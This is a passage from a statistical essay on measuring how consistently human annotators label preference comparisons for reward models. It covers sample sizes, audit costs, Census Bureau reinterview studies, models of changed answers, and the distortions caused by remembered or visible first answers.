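Suppose a company wants to know whether clearer guidelines would reduce g from 25 to 20 percent. It assigns comparisons at random to the old and new guidelines and repeats some from each arm. The number of repeats per arm is

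n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [g₁(1 − g₁) + g₂(1 − g₂)] / (g₁ − g₂)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 percent in a two-sided test, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. Each arm therefore needs 7.85 × 0.3475 / 0.0025, or about 1,090 repeats. With different annotators in each arm and the design effect of 1.95, this rises to about 2,130 per arm. The company could need fewer repeats if the same people worked under both sets of guidelines, since their personal habits would largely cancel out. This works only if they can set the new guidelines aside when they return to the old ones.

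Small improvements are much more expensive to detect. A fall from 25 to 23 percent takes about 7,150 independent repeats per arm.

The same formula applies to the swapped arm. In the earlier example of a moderate position effect, distinguishing the rates of 48 and 52 percent takes about 2,450 repeats in each arm. If all annotators favor the same position, about 195 ordinary first-round labels are enough to detect the effect.

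### One annotator's rate

Estimating one annotator's rate of changed answers to within 10 percentage points takes about 72 repeats. That margin can barely separate someone who changes 25 percent of their answers from someone who changes 35 percent. Even so, a workforce of 100 people would need about 7,200 repeats.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, are more optimistic about using repeats to check individual annotators. In their model, an annotator considers some comparisons carefully and chooses at random on the rest. They calculated that, on three of four preference datasets, even an ideal expert would have to check between 100 and 500 labels to distinguish a fully careful annotator from a less careful one, because most of the comparisons were close. They argue that repeats can distinguish them with fewer labels, since comparing annotators with themselves removes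 differences of taste.

That depends on how often a careful annotator changes an answer. Using their model, the table shows how many repeats it takes to identify someone who guesses on a fifth of all comparisons, with a 5 percent risk of error in each direction:

| Answers changed by a careful annotator | Answers changed by one who guesses on a fifth | Repeats required |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 30 |
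| 5% | 14% | 110 |
| 25% | 30% | 860 |

Liu and colleagues expect careful annotators to be highly consistent, which would put a company near the top of the table. The results of the studies that left days or weeks between repeats suggest the bottom row instead, where repeats may need more labels than the expert checks they were meant to replace. Repeats are therefore practical for testing individual annotators only on comparisons that careful people find easy.

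### Repeats required for each purpose

The table lists the main results for g near 25 percent, using 95 percent confidence intervals and tests with 80 percent power at the 5 percent significance level. "Clustered" means 20 repeats per annotator with a correlation of 0.05.

| Purpose | Independent repeats | Clustered repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Overall rate to within 6 points | 200 | 390 |
| Overall rate to within 3 points | 800 | 1,560 |
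| Five types of task, each to within 3 points | 4,000 | 7,800 |
| Fall from 25% to 20% | 1,090 per arm | 2,130 per arm |
| Fall from 25% to 23% | 7,150 per arm | 13,950 per arm |
| One annotator's rate to within 10 points | 72 | does not apply |

### The size of the 2022 census test

The U.S. Census Bureau needed a far larger sample in 2022 because it was looking for a small difference. In *American Community Survey 2022 Content Test*, its request for permission to run the study, the Bureau calculated that 120,000 addresses would give an 80 percent chance of detecting a two-point difference in g between versions of the questionnaire. It accepted a 10 percent chance of a false alarm instead of the usual 5 percent, which reduces the sample needed by about a fifth.

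Two official documents disagree about which question determined the size of the test. The request names the question about electric vehicles, because it applied to the fewest respondents. The *2022 American Community Survey Content Test Evaluation Report* gives the same kind of reason but names the household roster, the list of people living at an address. In both accounts, the smallest group determined the size of the whole test. Likewise, if a company wants a rate for a rare type of task, that type will determine the total sample size unless the company samples it more heavily.

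The Bureau planned about 58,800 follow-up interviews of 20 minutes each, or 19,600 hours of respondents' time. It planned 80,000 hours for the original interviews, so measuring consistency and bias would add about a quarter to that time. According to the evaluation report, only 32 to 34 percent of eligible households answered the follow-up. That left between 5,300 and 5,600 follow-up interviews for each version.

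By the Bureau's looser standard, detecting a fall in g from 25 to 23 percent takes about 5,640 independent repeats per version, so the test was close to the required size for a question with a g of 25 percent. Many census questions have a lower g and need fewer repeats, but questions that apply to only some households had fewer answers to compare.

Annotators can repeat a comparison much faster than an interviewer can repeat a questionnaire. *Skywork-Reward-V2* gives a time of 10 seconds to 5 minutes per comparison, so 1,560 repeats take between 4 and 130 hours.

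### Participation and savings

Households are hard to reach a second time. For the 2010 reinterview, the Census Bureau sampled 11,000 households in the states and 950 in Puerto Rico, removed empty homes and households that had not given a census interview, and sent 8,747 cases to its telephone interviewers. Participation was 70.9 percent in the states and 71.4 percent in Puerto Rico, which implies about 6,200 reinterviews, roughly half the households sampled.

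The follow-up to a similar test in 2016 did worse. Spiers reports in *Coverage and Nonresponse Bias in the 2016 American Community Survey Content Follow-Up* that about 16,000 households answered and 18,500 eligible households did not. Completion also fell in the reinterviews used to check on interviewers for the national crime survey, from 79 percent in 2013 to 73 percent in 2016, according to Savage in *Moving from Decentralized to Centralized Reinterview*.

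Older people were more likely to answer the follow-up. In 2016, people aged 65 or over made up 30 percent of those who answered and 21 percent of those who did not.

The 2016 follow-up also cost more than the Bureau had expected, and Spiers examined its weaknesses to help the Bureau decide whether to hold another in 2022. She considered alternatives such as comparing the answers with government records, but concluded that the consistency of answers is difficult to study without a reinterview. The Bureau went ahead with the 2022 follow-up, but saved money on the first round by recontacting only 28,000 of the households that had not responded, which made the results less precise.

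Cost-cutting has also reduced follow-up work in other programmes. The U.S. Census Bureau aims to complete 80 percent of eligible quality-control reinterviews. In the Current Population Survey's cycle from January 2019 to March 2020, it completed 16,500 of 21,000, or 78.6 percent. Officials told the U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General that shortfalls occurred partly because the Bureau lacked staff and was making fewer calls and visits to save money. In October 2012, budget cuts led the Bureau to shrink a related operation, in which staff contacted households again about missing or inconsistent answers. Statisticians then had to fill in more of the missing answers.

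The content reinterview may have been dropped too. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Census Evaluations and Experiments* lists no such study for the 2020 census. It gives no reason, so the omission is not evidence that the Bureau was saving money.

These documents report reinterview cases, hours and completion rates, but none gives a price per reinterview. A company could not use such a price anyway, because much of the Bureau's effort goes into finding people and persuading them to talk, which a company doesn't need to do with annotators who are already at work.

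### A budget for 100,000 comparisons

Published prices for human preference labels vary widely. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, estimate that commissioning such data would cost $1.30 to $1.55 per sample for annotators' labour alone. They derived this from an earlier project that spent at least $60,000 on about 39,000 to 45,000 samples. *Skywork-Reward-V2* puts its own cost at $0.10 to $0.70 per comparison.

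At $1.30, the first round of 100,000 comparisons costs $130,000. The table shows what different audits would add, using the clustered figures except for individual annotators:

| Audit | Repeats | Annotators' pay | Share of first-round cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall rate to within 3 points | 1,560 | $2,030 | 1.6% |
| The same, plus a swapped arm of equal size | 3,120 | $4,060 | 3.1% |
| Fall from 25% to 20% under new guidelines | 4,260 | $5,540 | 4.3% |
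| Rates for 100 annotators, each to within 10 points | 7,200 | $9,360 | 7.2% |
| Rates for five types of task, each to within 3 points | 7,800 | $10,140 | 7.8% |

The last column doesn't depend on the price of a label, as long as repeat answers cost the same as first answers. If experts charge $30 per comparison, the basic audit costs $46,800, compared with $3 million for the first round. At Skywork's prices, the basic audit costs between $156 and $1,092.

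Staff time can easily cost more than the repeats. If an engineer and an auditor together need 15 days to adapt the software, draw the sample and analyse the results, at $800 a day, their time adds $12,000 to the first audit. This brings the total to about $14,000, or 11 percent of the cost of the first round. If later audits take three days, each costs about $4,400. A company that expects to audit only once therefore saves little by cutting the number of repeats from 1,560 to 800.

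In the larger audits, repeats also make up 7 or 8 percent of the queue, which may be enough for annotators to notice them.

Having an AI judge repeat its labels costs almost nothing by comparison. Banerjee and colleagues paid one to two cents per pair for artificial data, including generating the conversation and having a language model judge the two responses 32 times. On average, 91.9 percent of the votes on helpfulness and 88.1 percent of those on summaries matched the majority for that pair. The researchers caution that a consistent judge may not share people's preferences.

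### Repeats, second annotators or new comparisons

The $2,030 for the basic audit could instead buy 1,560 new comparisons, increasing the dataset by 1.6 percent. If a reward model's random error shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, the new comparisons would reduce that error by less than 1 percent.

Experiments also suggest that extra labels bring diminishing returns, although the size of the gain depends on the data. Banerjee and colleagues trained a small language model to write summaries, using increasing numbers of human preference labels, and had an AI judge compare its summaries with reference versions. Going from 8,000 to 10,000 labels raised the model's win rate from 45 to 52 percent, but the next 2,000 labels, worth $2,600, raised it only to 53 percent. The exact gains are uncertain because there were only two training runs at each size. At a much larger scale, *Skywork-Reward-V2*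 reports that adding 12 million unchecked comparisons to its starting set brought almost no improvement, whereas adding carefully selected ones improved results.

A company with only a few thousand labels would probably gain more from 1,560 new comparisons than from a precise audit, and a pilot of 200 repeats would be enough. In the helpfulness experiments by Banerjee and colleagues, models trained on fewer than 800 human-labelled examples barely improved on the untrained ones.

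Second annotators are better than repeats for improving the labels themselves. Suppose the company wants to estimate what share of its annotators would choose response A in a particular comparison. Let V be the total variance of one answer and I the index of inconsistency among annotators on that comparison. The average of two answers then has this variance:

from two different annotators: V/2

from the same annotator twice: V(1 − I/2)

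With an index of 50 percent, adding a second annotator halves the variance, while asking the same annotator again reduces it by only a quarter. The two methods reduce variance equally only when the index is 100 percent, meaning that annotators have no lasting differences. A company that wants more reliable labels should therefore pay for second annotators and buy repeats only to measure stability.

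The gap between how often annotators change their own answers and how often they disagree with colleagues shows how much of the disagreement is lasting, so it is best to buy both repeat labels from the same annotators and second labels from different ones. If those rates are 25 percent and 33 percent, 1,560 labels of each kind estimate the 8-point gap to within about 3 points, before allowing for clustering. Using the same comparisons for both usually narrows the margin, because difficult comparisons tend to raise both rates. Together, the two sets of labels cost about $4,060 in annotators' pay.

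## What a changed answer can mean

If an audit finds that 250 of 1,000 repeated labels changed, what the company should do depends on why they changed. There are at least five possible reasons. The annotator may have misread a response or clicked the wrong button. They may have found the responses almost equal, as Ben does with the tenant's two replies, and chosen differently on different days. They may have had no opinion and picked a response because the task required one. They may have changed their mind, for instance after learning that the advice in one response was out of date. Or the task may have been different the second time, because the company had revised its guidelines or the software had swapped the responses.

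### Two, three and four askings

Two answers to each comparison can't separate these explanations. Imagine three simplified versions of the audit, in which letters assigned by lot give A and B half the wins each:

- Slips: annotators have a settled preference on every comparison but record the opposite 14.6 percent of the time.
- Guesses: annotators choose at random on half of the comparisons and never waver on the rest.
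- Changes of mind: between the first and second rounds, annotators permanently reverse their preference on a quarter of the comparisons.

All three versions lead to the same expected table of first and second answers, with a gross difference rate, g, of 25 percent and an index of inconsistency of 50 percent. A third round helps:

| | Slips | Guesses | Changes of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer changed between rounds 1 and 2 | 250 | 250 | 250 |
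| Of these, third answer matches the second | 125 | 125 | 250 |
| Answer stayed the same in rounds 1 and 2 | 750 | 750 | 750 |
| Of these, third answer is the same again | 625 | 625 | 750 |

When asked a third time, annotators who changed their minds keep their new answer, while those who slipped or guessed go back to the old one half the time. Suppose 25 percent of answers differ between the first and second rounds. If people kept changing their minds at that rate, 37.5 percent of answers would differ between the first and third rounds. If the differences came from slips or guesses, the rate would stay at 25 percent however far apart the rounds were.

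Slips and guesses still look identical after three rounds. A fourth begins to separate them, as the expected results for 1,600 comparisons show:

| Four answers to one comparison | Slips | Guesses |
|---|---|---|
| All the same | 850 | 900 |
| Three to one | 600 | 400 |
| Two to two | 150 | 300 |

Guessing produces twice as many even splits. But few companies will ask four times, and annotators who see a comparison that often are likely to remember it. Even unlimited repeats could not distinguish someone exactly torn between two responses from someone with no opinion, since both choose each response half the time. That requires other evidence, such as whether they choose "no preference" when the task offers it.

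### No opinion, or a vague question

Political scientists have argued about changed answers for decades. Philip Converse's *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964) reported on a study that asked the same American voters the same policy questions about every two years. On a typical question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected by chance. If opinion was evenly divided, that means a g of 35 percent and an index of 70 percent.

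Converse concluded that many of these people had no real attitude to report. Smith's review of the dispute, *Nonattitudes* (1981), explains the "black-and-white" model behind this conclusion. The model divides people into those who never change their answer and those who answer at random. Under this model, anyone who switched sides between the first two interviews must be guessing, so their second and third answers should be unrelated. Those who did not switch include both people with firm views and people who happened to guess the same side twice. For a question about the government's role in electric power and housing, the model predicted the third round of answers almost perfectly. On other questions it came close enough to suggest that real changes of mind played only a small part.

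Smith gives two more reasons why Converse ruled out real change as the main explanation. The overall division of opinion barely moved, so thousands of changes of opinion would have had to cancel each other out. Answers four years apart were also typically as closely related as answers two years apart.

Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, reanalysed the same interviews and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. He attributed almost all of the inconsistency to vague questions and answer categories, and almost none to the respondents. As a simplified example, suppose that answers have a correlation of 0.4 between any two interviews, whether two or four years apart. Under a model in which each answer is a true opinion plus a fresh error, this pattern implies that the true opinions did not change at all and that error made up 60 percent of the variance in single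 answers. Converse had taken the same lack of decline as evidence that respondents were guessing.

If people's probabilities of giving each answer stay fixed and their errors are independent, those who switched from A to B are exactly as likely to choose A in the third interview as those who switched from B to A. A lack of any relation between switchers' second and third answers is therefore evidence against lasting changes of mind, but it can't distinguish slips from guesses.

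Converse also found that people's party loyalties were far more stable than their views on policy, so they could give steady answers when they had an opinion to report. According to Smith, he doubted that a team that had written reliable questions on other subjects would write unreliable ones about policy. Achen replied that the questions were weak enough that Converse revised them before putting them to congressmen. He also found only slight differences in how well different kinds of people understood the questions, whereas one would expect uninformed people to do most of the guessing.

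Experiments with "don't know" answers partly support Converse. Smith reports that explicitly offering this option typically raises the share of people who choose it by 20 to 25 percentage points. In a 1978 survey that asked people to place themselves on a scale from liberal to conservative, that share rose from 4.7 to 22.4 percent. But Smith argues that people fall along a continuum rather than dividing sharply into those with attitudes and those without. *An Extension and Test of Converse's "Black-and-White" Model of Response Stability* (Hill, 2001) adds a group of people who really change their opinions, and estimates the size of each group.

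Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, argue that Converse and Achen both wrongly assume that a person normally has one coherent attitude to each issue. They say most people hold conflicting considerations and answer from whichever ones come to mind. They describe a man who could not decide whether the government should guarantee incomes, because he thought the rich were mostly undeserving but was angry at people who refused to work. He had plenty of opinions, but no single attitude that a better question would have uncovered. Ben has the same kind of difficulty with the tenant's replies.

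This account also explains why earlier questions can change later answers. In a Cold War experiment that Zaller and Feldman cite, 37 percent of Americans would allow communist reporters into the United States, but 73 percent would if they were first asked whether the Soviet Union should admit American reporters. A model with only random errors would not predict this shift.

### Three readings of preference data

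If Converse's explanation holds for a set of preference labels, guesses pull every majority towards 50 percent. Suppose 60 percent of annotators have firm preferences, which favour response A by 90 to 10, and the other 40 percent guess. The recorded split will be 74 to 26, and the reward model's scores for the two responses will differ by about 1.0 instead of 2.2. The company could offer a "no preference" button, or stop collecting labels on exchanges that nobody has a reason to care about.

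On Achen's reading, annotators have stable preferences, and their answers change because the task is vague. Annotators told to choose the "better" response must decide how to weigh accuracy against tone, and they may not decide the same way every time. If this reading is right, the company should ask more specific questions. Removing inconsistent annotators would be a mistake, because they have real preferences that the task didn't capture.

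If Zaller and Feldman are right, an annotator's varying answers are the preference itself, and a reward model that learns a 60 percent chance of choosing A has learned that preference in full. The danger is that the task can skew the answers through what it brings to mind. For example, if a reminder about accuracy appears above every comparison, annotators will probably give accuracy more weight than users do.

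All of these explanations may apply within one dataset. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend excluding or downweighting answers that reflect no preference, and treating preferences constructed on the spot as weak but usable evidence. One annotator scored a chatbot's neutral reply about whether Kanye West was a good role model at 87 on one occasion and 54 on another. The researchers classed this as a constructed preference because the reply could seem either balanced or evasive.

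### Inferring a true answer

Some labeling questions have a true answer, such as whether a response contains an arithmetic mistake. For these, statisticians can use a latent class model, which treats the true answer as unseen and estimates how often annotators were wrong in each round.

Two rounds of yes-or-no answers leave five unknowns: the true share of yeses, each round's chance of missing a true yes, and each round's chance of recording a false one. The two-by-two table of first and second answers gives only three independent numbers, because its four shares must add up to one. Many combinations of error rates therefore fit the table equally well.

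In 1980, Hui and Walter removed the need to assume that both rounds are equally accurate by dividing the population into two groups with different true shares but the same error rates. Each group's table gives three independent numbers, so the two tables together give six, enough to estimate the two true shares and four error rates. The errors in the two rounds must still be independent.

Suppose a company wants to know how often annotators miss unsafe responses. It could use ordinary conversations and conversations with people trying to provoke unsafe responses as its two groups. The true share of unsafe responses would certainly differ between the groups, but the error rates might too, since deliberate attempts probably produce subtler cases. The auditor could not detect a difference in error rates from the fit of the model, because estimating the six unknowns uses all six numbers.

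A third measurement removes the need for groups. Three yes-or-no answers can form eight patterns, whose frequencies give seven independent numbers, enough to estimate seven unknowns. Biemer describes a drug survey that measured past-year marijuana use in three parts of the interview. Two of these measures had similar average indexes of inconsistency, 9.0 and 10.5 percent, but the model estimated that one missed 7.7 percent of users and the other 1.2 percent. Because only about 8 percent of people had used marijuana, missing some users had little effect on the index. Further analysis suggested that occasional users denied using the drug when asked how recently they had taken it, but admitted it when asked how often.

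### The multiple-race table again

Latent class models change how we should read the table comparing the 1998 census rehearsal with its follow-up survey. The original index of 83 percent for reports of several races assumes that the two surveys were equally reliable. Biemer applied the Hui–Walter method, with Hispanic and non-Hispanic people as the two groups, and got an index of 44.6 percent for the census and 94.1 percent for the follow-up, which means the follow-up was the less reliable of the two.

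The groups differed in how often they reported several races. Biemer and Woltman found that 41.3 percent of Hispanic people did so in the census and 8.4 percent in the follow-up, compared with 1.8 and 2.7 percent of non-Hispanic people. But the method requires both groups to have the same error rates, and Biemer doubts that they did. He therefore fitted a fuller model that used five racial categories and the three test areas, and let error rates differ between the two groups. Biemer and Woltman had earlier fitted a similar model.

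| Analysis | Index for the census | Index for the follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Original index, equal errors assumed | 83.1% | 83.1% |
| Biemer, two groups | 44.6% | 94.1% |
| Biemer and Woltman, fuller model | 58.3% | 85.5% |
| Biemer, fuller model | 67.1% | 91.7% |

The follow-up is less reliable than the census in every model with separate error rates, although these models all use the same data and assume independent errors. The census's own level of unreliability is much less certain, since its index ranges from 45 to 67 percent. An analyst who took the follow-up as the truth would conclude that the census had overstated the share of people with several races by 3.4 percentage points. Biemer and Woltman's model attributes 2.3 points of this gap to overstatement by the census and 1.1 points to understatement by the follow-up.

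These estimates depend on people having a true race, which Biemer and Woltman define as the answer that an ideal method of asking would obtain. They admit that this concept may not be meaningful for everyone.

### The index as a share of guesses

Another model, which Biemer credits to the statistician Guggenmoos-Holzmann, does not rely on true answers. It divides people into a conclusive group, who always give the same answer, and an inconclusive group, who answer at random. The index of inconsistency then equals the share of people in the inconclusive group, so an index of 50 percent would mean that half of the answers were random.

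Reading the index as the share of guesses requires guessed and sure answers to be yes equally often. Suppose annotators are sure about 80 percent of responses and flag a tenth of those as unsafe. They guess on the remaining 20 percent and flag half of them. The gross difference rate is then 10 percent and the overall share of flags is 18 percent, which gives an index of 34 percent, 14 points above the actual share of guesses. Biemer reports that Guggenmoos-Holzmann and a colleague considered the requirement implausible for most surveys, because people who are hard to classify tend to differ from the rest.

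For preference labels, assigning the letters A and B at random meets the requirement, because each letter then wins half the time in both groups. In the earlier hypothetical audit, where a newer chatbot beat an older one in 80 percent of comparisons, the index was 50 percent when answers were coded by letter and 78 percent when they were coded by model. The 78 percent figure can be the share of random answers only if annotators who answer at random pick the newer model 80 percent of the time.

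The coding by model also rules out the explanation that annotators tossed a fair coin on 500 of the 1,000 comparisons. If they had, the older model would have won both rounds in about 125 of them, but it did so in only 75. Annotators must therefore have leaned towards the newer model in many of their unstable answers.

### Splitting the disagreement between annotators

An auditor can learn something about disagreement without deciding between these explanations. Take one comparison, and let p be an annotator's probability of choosing A. It varies from one annotator to another, with an average of P. Two different annotators disagree with probability

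d = 2P(1 − P)

while the gross difference rate is, as before,

g = 2 × the average of p(1 − p)

The average of p(1 − p) equals P(1 − P) minus the variance of p. Subtracting g from d therefore leaves

d − g = 2 × the variance of p

The difference d − g is the part of the disagreement that comes from lasting differences between people. With three or more labels, it equals the sum of the variances for the separate labels. The result also holds for averages over many items.

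In the four-task study by Abercrombie and colleagues, d was 33.3 percent and g was 25.8 percent. Lasting differences therefore account for 7.5 percentage points, and about three quarters of the disagreement between annotators is no more than they show with themselves. The split varies by task:

| Task | Between annotators (d) | Within annotators (g) | d − g | g as a share of d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
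| Offensive language | 31.7% | 25.6% | 6.1 points | 81% |
| Sentiment | 36.4% | 30.8% | 5.6 points | 85% |
| Entailment | 41.4% | 27.4% | 14.0 points | 66% |
| Anaphora | 23.8% | 19.5% | 4.3 points | 82% |

The annotators' lasting differences were largest over whether one sentence follows from another, larger even than over what is offensive. This ranking is tentative because the study had only 16 annotators and 50 items per task. The researchers also chose items on which earlier annotators had disagreed, so the three-quarters figure may not hold for ordinary items. If annotators remembered their first answers, the lasting differences would look too large, and if their standards drifted, the differences would look too small.

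Annotators can differ even when d − g is small. For a choice between two labels, nearly the same overall figures would result if half of the annotators chose the more common label 98 percent of the time and the other half 60 percent of the time. The two groups, much like Ana and Ben, differ in how sure they are, but both favor the same label.

### A grid that failed its test

Abercrombie and colleagues hoped to use the two kinds of agreement to diagnose individual items. Their grid has four cells:

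| | Annotators disagree with each other | Annotators agree with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators repeat their own answers | Subjective | Straightforward |
| Annotators change their own answers | Ambiguous, difficult or poorly labelled | Systematic errors or changed values |

It is plausible that people with firm but different views would each repeat their own answers but disagree with one another, while an ambiguous item would lead everyone to waver between answers. In the grid, 14.5 percent of the items fell in the subjective cell and 36.5 percent in the ambiguous one.

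To test the grid, two researchers with experience in language technology marked items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. If the grid worked, items with different marks should have had different patterns of agreement. The differences were small and not statistically significant (p = 0.26).

This failure does not prove the idea wrong, because the test was weak. The two experts agreed poorly overall on the marks themselves, with a kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0.47 for entailment, 0.26 for offensive language, 0.11 for sentiment and 0.02 for anaphora. The position of each item on the grid was also uncertain. With 16 annotators and a typical within-annotator agreement of 74 percent, chance alone would give an item's agreement figure a standard deviation of about 11 points, and the observed standard deviation across items was only 16. An auditor can use d − g to describe a large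 set of comparisons, but a few repeats are not enough evidence to sort single comparisons into subjective and ambiguous.

### Removing the noise

Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, used repeats to estimate what annotators would say without their inconsistencies. They define a person's primary label as the one that the person would give most often if asked many times without remembering earlier answers. The flip rate, f, is the chance that a recorded label differs from it. With two possible labels and the same flip rate throughout, two answers differ when exactly one of them has flipped, so g = 2f(1 − f), and therefore

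f = (1 − √(1 − 2g)) / 2

Gordon and colleagues applied this to a collection of 1.8 million online comments that annotators had labeled toxic or not toxic. The collection included 100,696 repeated labels. They grouped the comments by how much annotators disagreed and estimated a flip rate for each group. The average flip rate was 12.2 percent. In one group, annotators changed 29.1 percent of their answers, which implies a flip rate of 17.6 percent. Correcting for that rate changes a 60 to 40 split to about 65 to 35.

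Much of the disagreement remained after the correction. The researchers imagined a program that always predicts the majority label. When it called a comment toxic, 71 percent of the recorded labels and 77 percent of the estimated primary labels matched. In a collection of web pages rated for adult content, the correction raised agreement with the majority only from 79.1 to 79.5 percent, so the researchers concluded that nearly all of that disagreement was real.

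Gordon and colleagues could check part of the method because some annotators had labelled the same toxic comment three or more times. They took each person's most frequent answer as the primary label, which gave them 2,662 cases. The correction moved the perfect program's measured accuracy only 27 percent of the way from the uncorrected figure to the figure based on these labels.

The result also depends on what a flip is. If the overall figures from Abercrombie and colleagues are treated as a choice between two labels, with d at 33.3 percent and g at 25.8 percent, a single flip rate of 15 percent would explain g, and removing the flips would leave annotators disagreeing about 16 percent of the time. But the figures would be about the same if half the annotators chose the common label 98 percent of the time and the other half chose it 60 percent of the time. Everyone would then have the same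 primary label, and no disagreement should remain once the flips are removed. Two rounds of answers aren't enough to tell which description is right. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge the related problem that a person who wavers between two labels might accept either, although their method counts only the primary one as correct.

One proposal for datasets without repeats is to estimate the flip rate from how well a program can predict each annotator's labels from those of similar annotators. This gave 16.3 percent on the toxic comments, not far from the 12.2 percent based on repeats, but 22.6 percent on the adult-content ratings, where repeats gave 5.4 percent. The method can overestimate the flip rate because it counts stable opinions that few others share as noise.

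*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) uses information about annotators' backgrounds to remove noisy labels while keeping systematic disagreements between groups. On artificial data with known right answers, its model recovered those answers better than traditional ways of combining labels. Real preference labels have no known right answers, so a company would still need to ask annotators again to check whether they would change the labels that such a model discards.

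## What an unchanged answer can hide

Suppose an audit finds that annotators changed only 5 percent of their labels. They may have firm preferences, but they may also have remembered their first answers, which would make the labels look more stable than they are. Or they may have misread the task the same way both times, in which case the labels are stable but possibly wrong.

### Remembered answers

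Half of the gross difference rate, g, estimates the simple response variance only if an annotator's two answers are independent. To see what memory does to the estimate, write the answers as y₁ and y₂, each 0 or 1. The squared difference (y₁ − y₂)² is 1 if the answer changed and 0 if it did not, so its average over all repeats is g. If annotator i has the same probability Pᵢ of answering 1 in both rounds, the expected squared difference is the variance of the first answer plus the variance of the second, minus twice their covariance:

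2Pᵢ(1 − Pᵢ) − 2 × covariance

The covariance measures how far the two answers depart from Pᵢ in the same direction. Let ρ be the average covariance divided by the simple response variance. Averaging over the population then gives

g = 2 × simple response variance × (1 − ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between the errors in the two rounds, and an "error" is how far an answer is from the annotator's own average, whether or not the answer is right. Biemer, who takes the formula from Hansen, Hurwitz and Pritzker, notes that these errors tend to be positively correlated, so half of g usually underestimates the response variance.

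If annotators would change 32 percent of their answers when judging every comparison afresh, and ρ is 0.5, the measured g will be only 16 percent. If the auditor assigned the response codes at random, the index of inconsistency then falls from 64 to 32 percent, which moves the labels from the Census Bureau's high band to its moderate one.

In the simplest case, annotators recall and copy their first choice on some repeats and judge the rest afresh. If they recall close comparisons as often as clear ones, ρ equals the share they copied, so a ρ of 0.5 means they copied half their answers. If they mainly remember the comparisons they struggled with, ρ is higher than that share, because those are the ones where a fresh judgement might have differed.

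Memory also makes some wavering look like lasting disagreement between annotators. Suppose different annotators disagree on 36 percent of comparisons, and the true g, the rate at which annotators disagree with their own earlier answers, is 32 percent. Lasting differences between people then account for 4 percentage points of the disagreement. If memory lowers the observed g to 16 percent, those differences seem to account for 20 points, and the company may conclude that its annotators hold opposing views.

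An auditor who knew ρ could correct g by dividing it by 1 − ρ, but two rounds of answers give only an upper limit on ρ. Independent answers with fixed probabilities differ at most half the time on average, so an observed g of 16 percent rules out a ρ above 0.68. The true rate could still be anywhere from 16 to 50 percent.

Ghosh (2011), in *Reinterview*, proposes asking respondents whether they remember their first answer and analysing the two groups separately. Half of g would then estimate the response variance among those who had forgotten. Ghosh does not test the method on data.

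Suppose an auditor asks annotators, after each of 1,000 second answers, whether they remember their first choice. They say they remember 400 and changed 20 of those (5 percent), while they changed 180 of the other 600 (30 percent). The overall rate of change, g, is 20 percent. If memory explains the whole gap between the groups, the rate for fresh judgements is 30 percent. If annotators remembered the clear-cut comparisons, which they would have answered the same way without remembering, 20 percent may be right. Annotators can also be wrong about what they remember.

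Remembering earlier answers does not always distort the results much. In the drug survey that Biemer describes, respondents answered overlapping questions about marijuana within a single interview, so they could easily keep their answers consistent. Yet the evidence for correlated errors was only marginally significant, and the best-fitting model left them out. For preference labels, randomly assigning the gap between rounds tests the effect of memory more directly than asking annotators what they recall.

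### Reinterviewers who could see the first answer

The person who conducts the second interview can also copy the first answer. Until 1994, reinterviewers for the Current Population Survey had the original answers for one group of households but not for another. When they had the answers, they were instructed to ask the questions again, then compare the answers, and then discuss any discrepancies with the respondent. If they followed these instructions, the two groups should have had similar discrepancy rates before any discussion.

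In *Reporting Errors and Labor Market Dynamics*, Poterba and Summers (1986) tabulated 25,314 reinterviews from the first half of 1981. Reinterviewers returned about a week after the original interview and asked about the same week it had covered, so a new job could not explain a changed answer. Classification as employed, unemployed or outside the labour force differed between the two interviews for 5.4 percent of people in the independent group, compared with 3.0 percent in the group where the reinterviewer had the first answers.

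Biemer and Forsman investigated which group's results were wrong. They derived inequalities that the two groups' results should satisfy if both kinds of reinterview worked as intended. The survey's data were inconsistent with these inequalities, and they found convincing evidence that the errors were in the group where reinterviewers discussed discrepancies.

Poterba and Summers suggest that some reinterviewers may have used the original answers as a guide when filling in the second form, because every discrepancy meant extra work. They inferred this from the figures and the incentive, without observing the reinterviewers. If copying explains the whole gap, it hid about 45 percent of the discrepancies, which corresponds to a ρ of 0.45 in the formula, on top of any effect from respondents remembering their earlier answers.

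Poterba and Summers therefore used the independent group to estimate how often answers differed, and the other group only to estimate which of two conflicting answers was right. Biemer and Bushery later doubted even that use in *Estimating the Error in Labor Force Data Using Markov Latent Class Analysis*, arguing that the answers people settled on after discussion still contained too many errors to count as the truth.

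Biemer and Bushery estimated the survey's errors without reinterviews, using the answers the same people gave in three consecutive months. By their estimate, the survey correctly classified about 82 percent of people who were truly unemployed in 1993. Estimates based on reinterviews were three to seven percentage points higher. One possible reason is that people made the same mistake in both interviews, so the reinterview didn't reveal it. Another is that Biemer and Bushery's model wrongly assumes that a person's status next month depends only on their status this month. They suspect both played a part.

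The Census Bureau had similar trouble with its survey of teachers. *The 1991-92 Teacher Follow-up Survey Reinterview and Extensive Reconciliation*, by Jenkins and Wetzel, describes a reinterview in which the interviewer's form showed the first answers. The Bureau gave the work to supervisors, hoping they would be better at ignoring those answers. Fourteen of the questions had also been asked in an independent reinterview in 1989, and on 12 of them, significantly fewer answers changed when the interviewer could see the first one. Jenkins and Wetzel attribute the difference to the visible answers, although the two reinterviews also took place in different years and used different grades of staff.

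Discussing the discrepancies with teachers also explained less than Jenkins and Wetzel had hoped. More than half of the reasons teachers gave were not on the interviewers' prepared lists, and about 43 percent of those unlisted reasons were "don't know" or "misunderstood question". Jenkins and Wetzel recommend finishing an independent reinterview before anyone raises the discrepancies.

### Two hundred covert swaps

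A company could check its data more cheaply by showing annotators their earlier choices and asking them to confirm each one, but this works only if annotators notice when the record is wrong.

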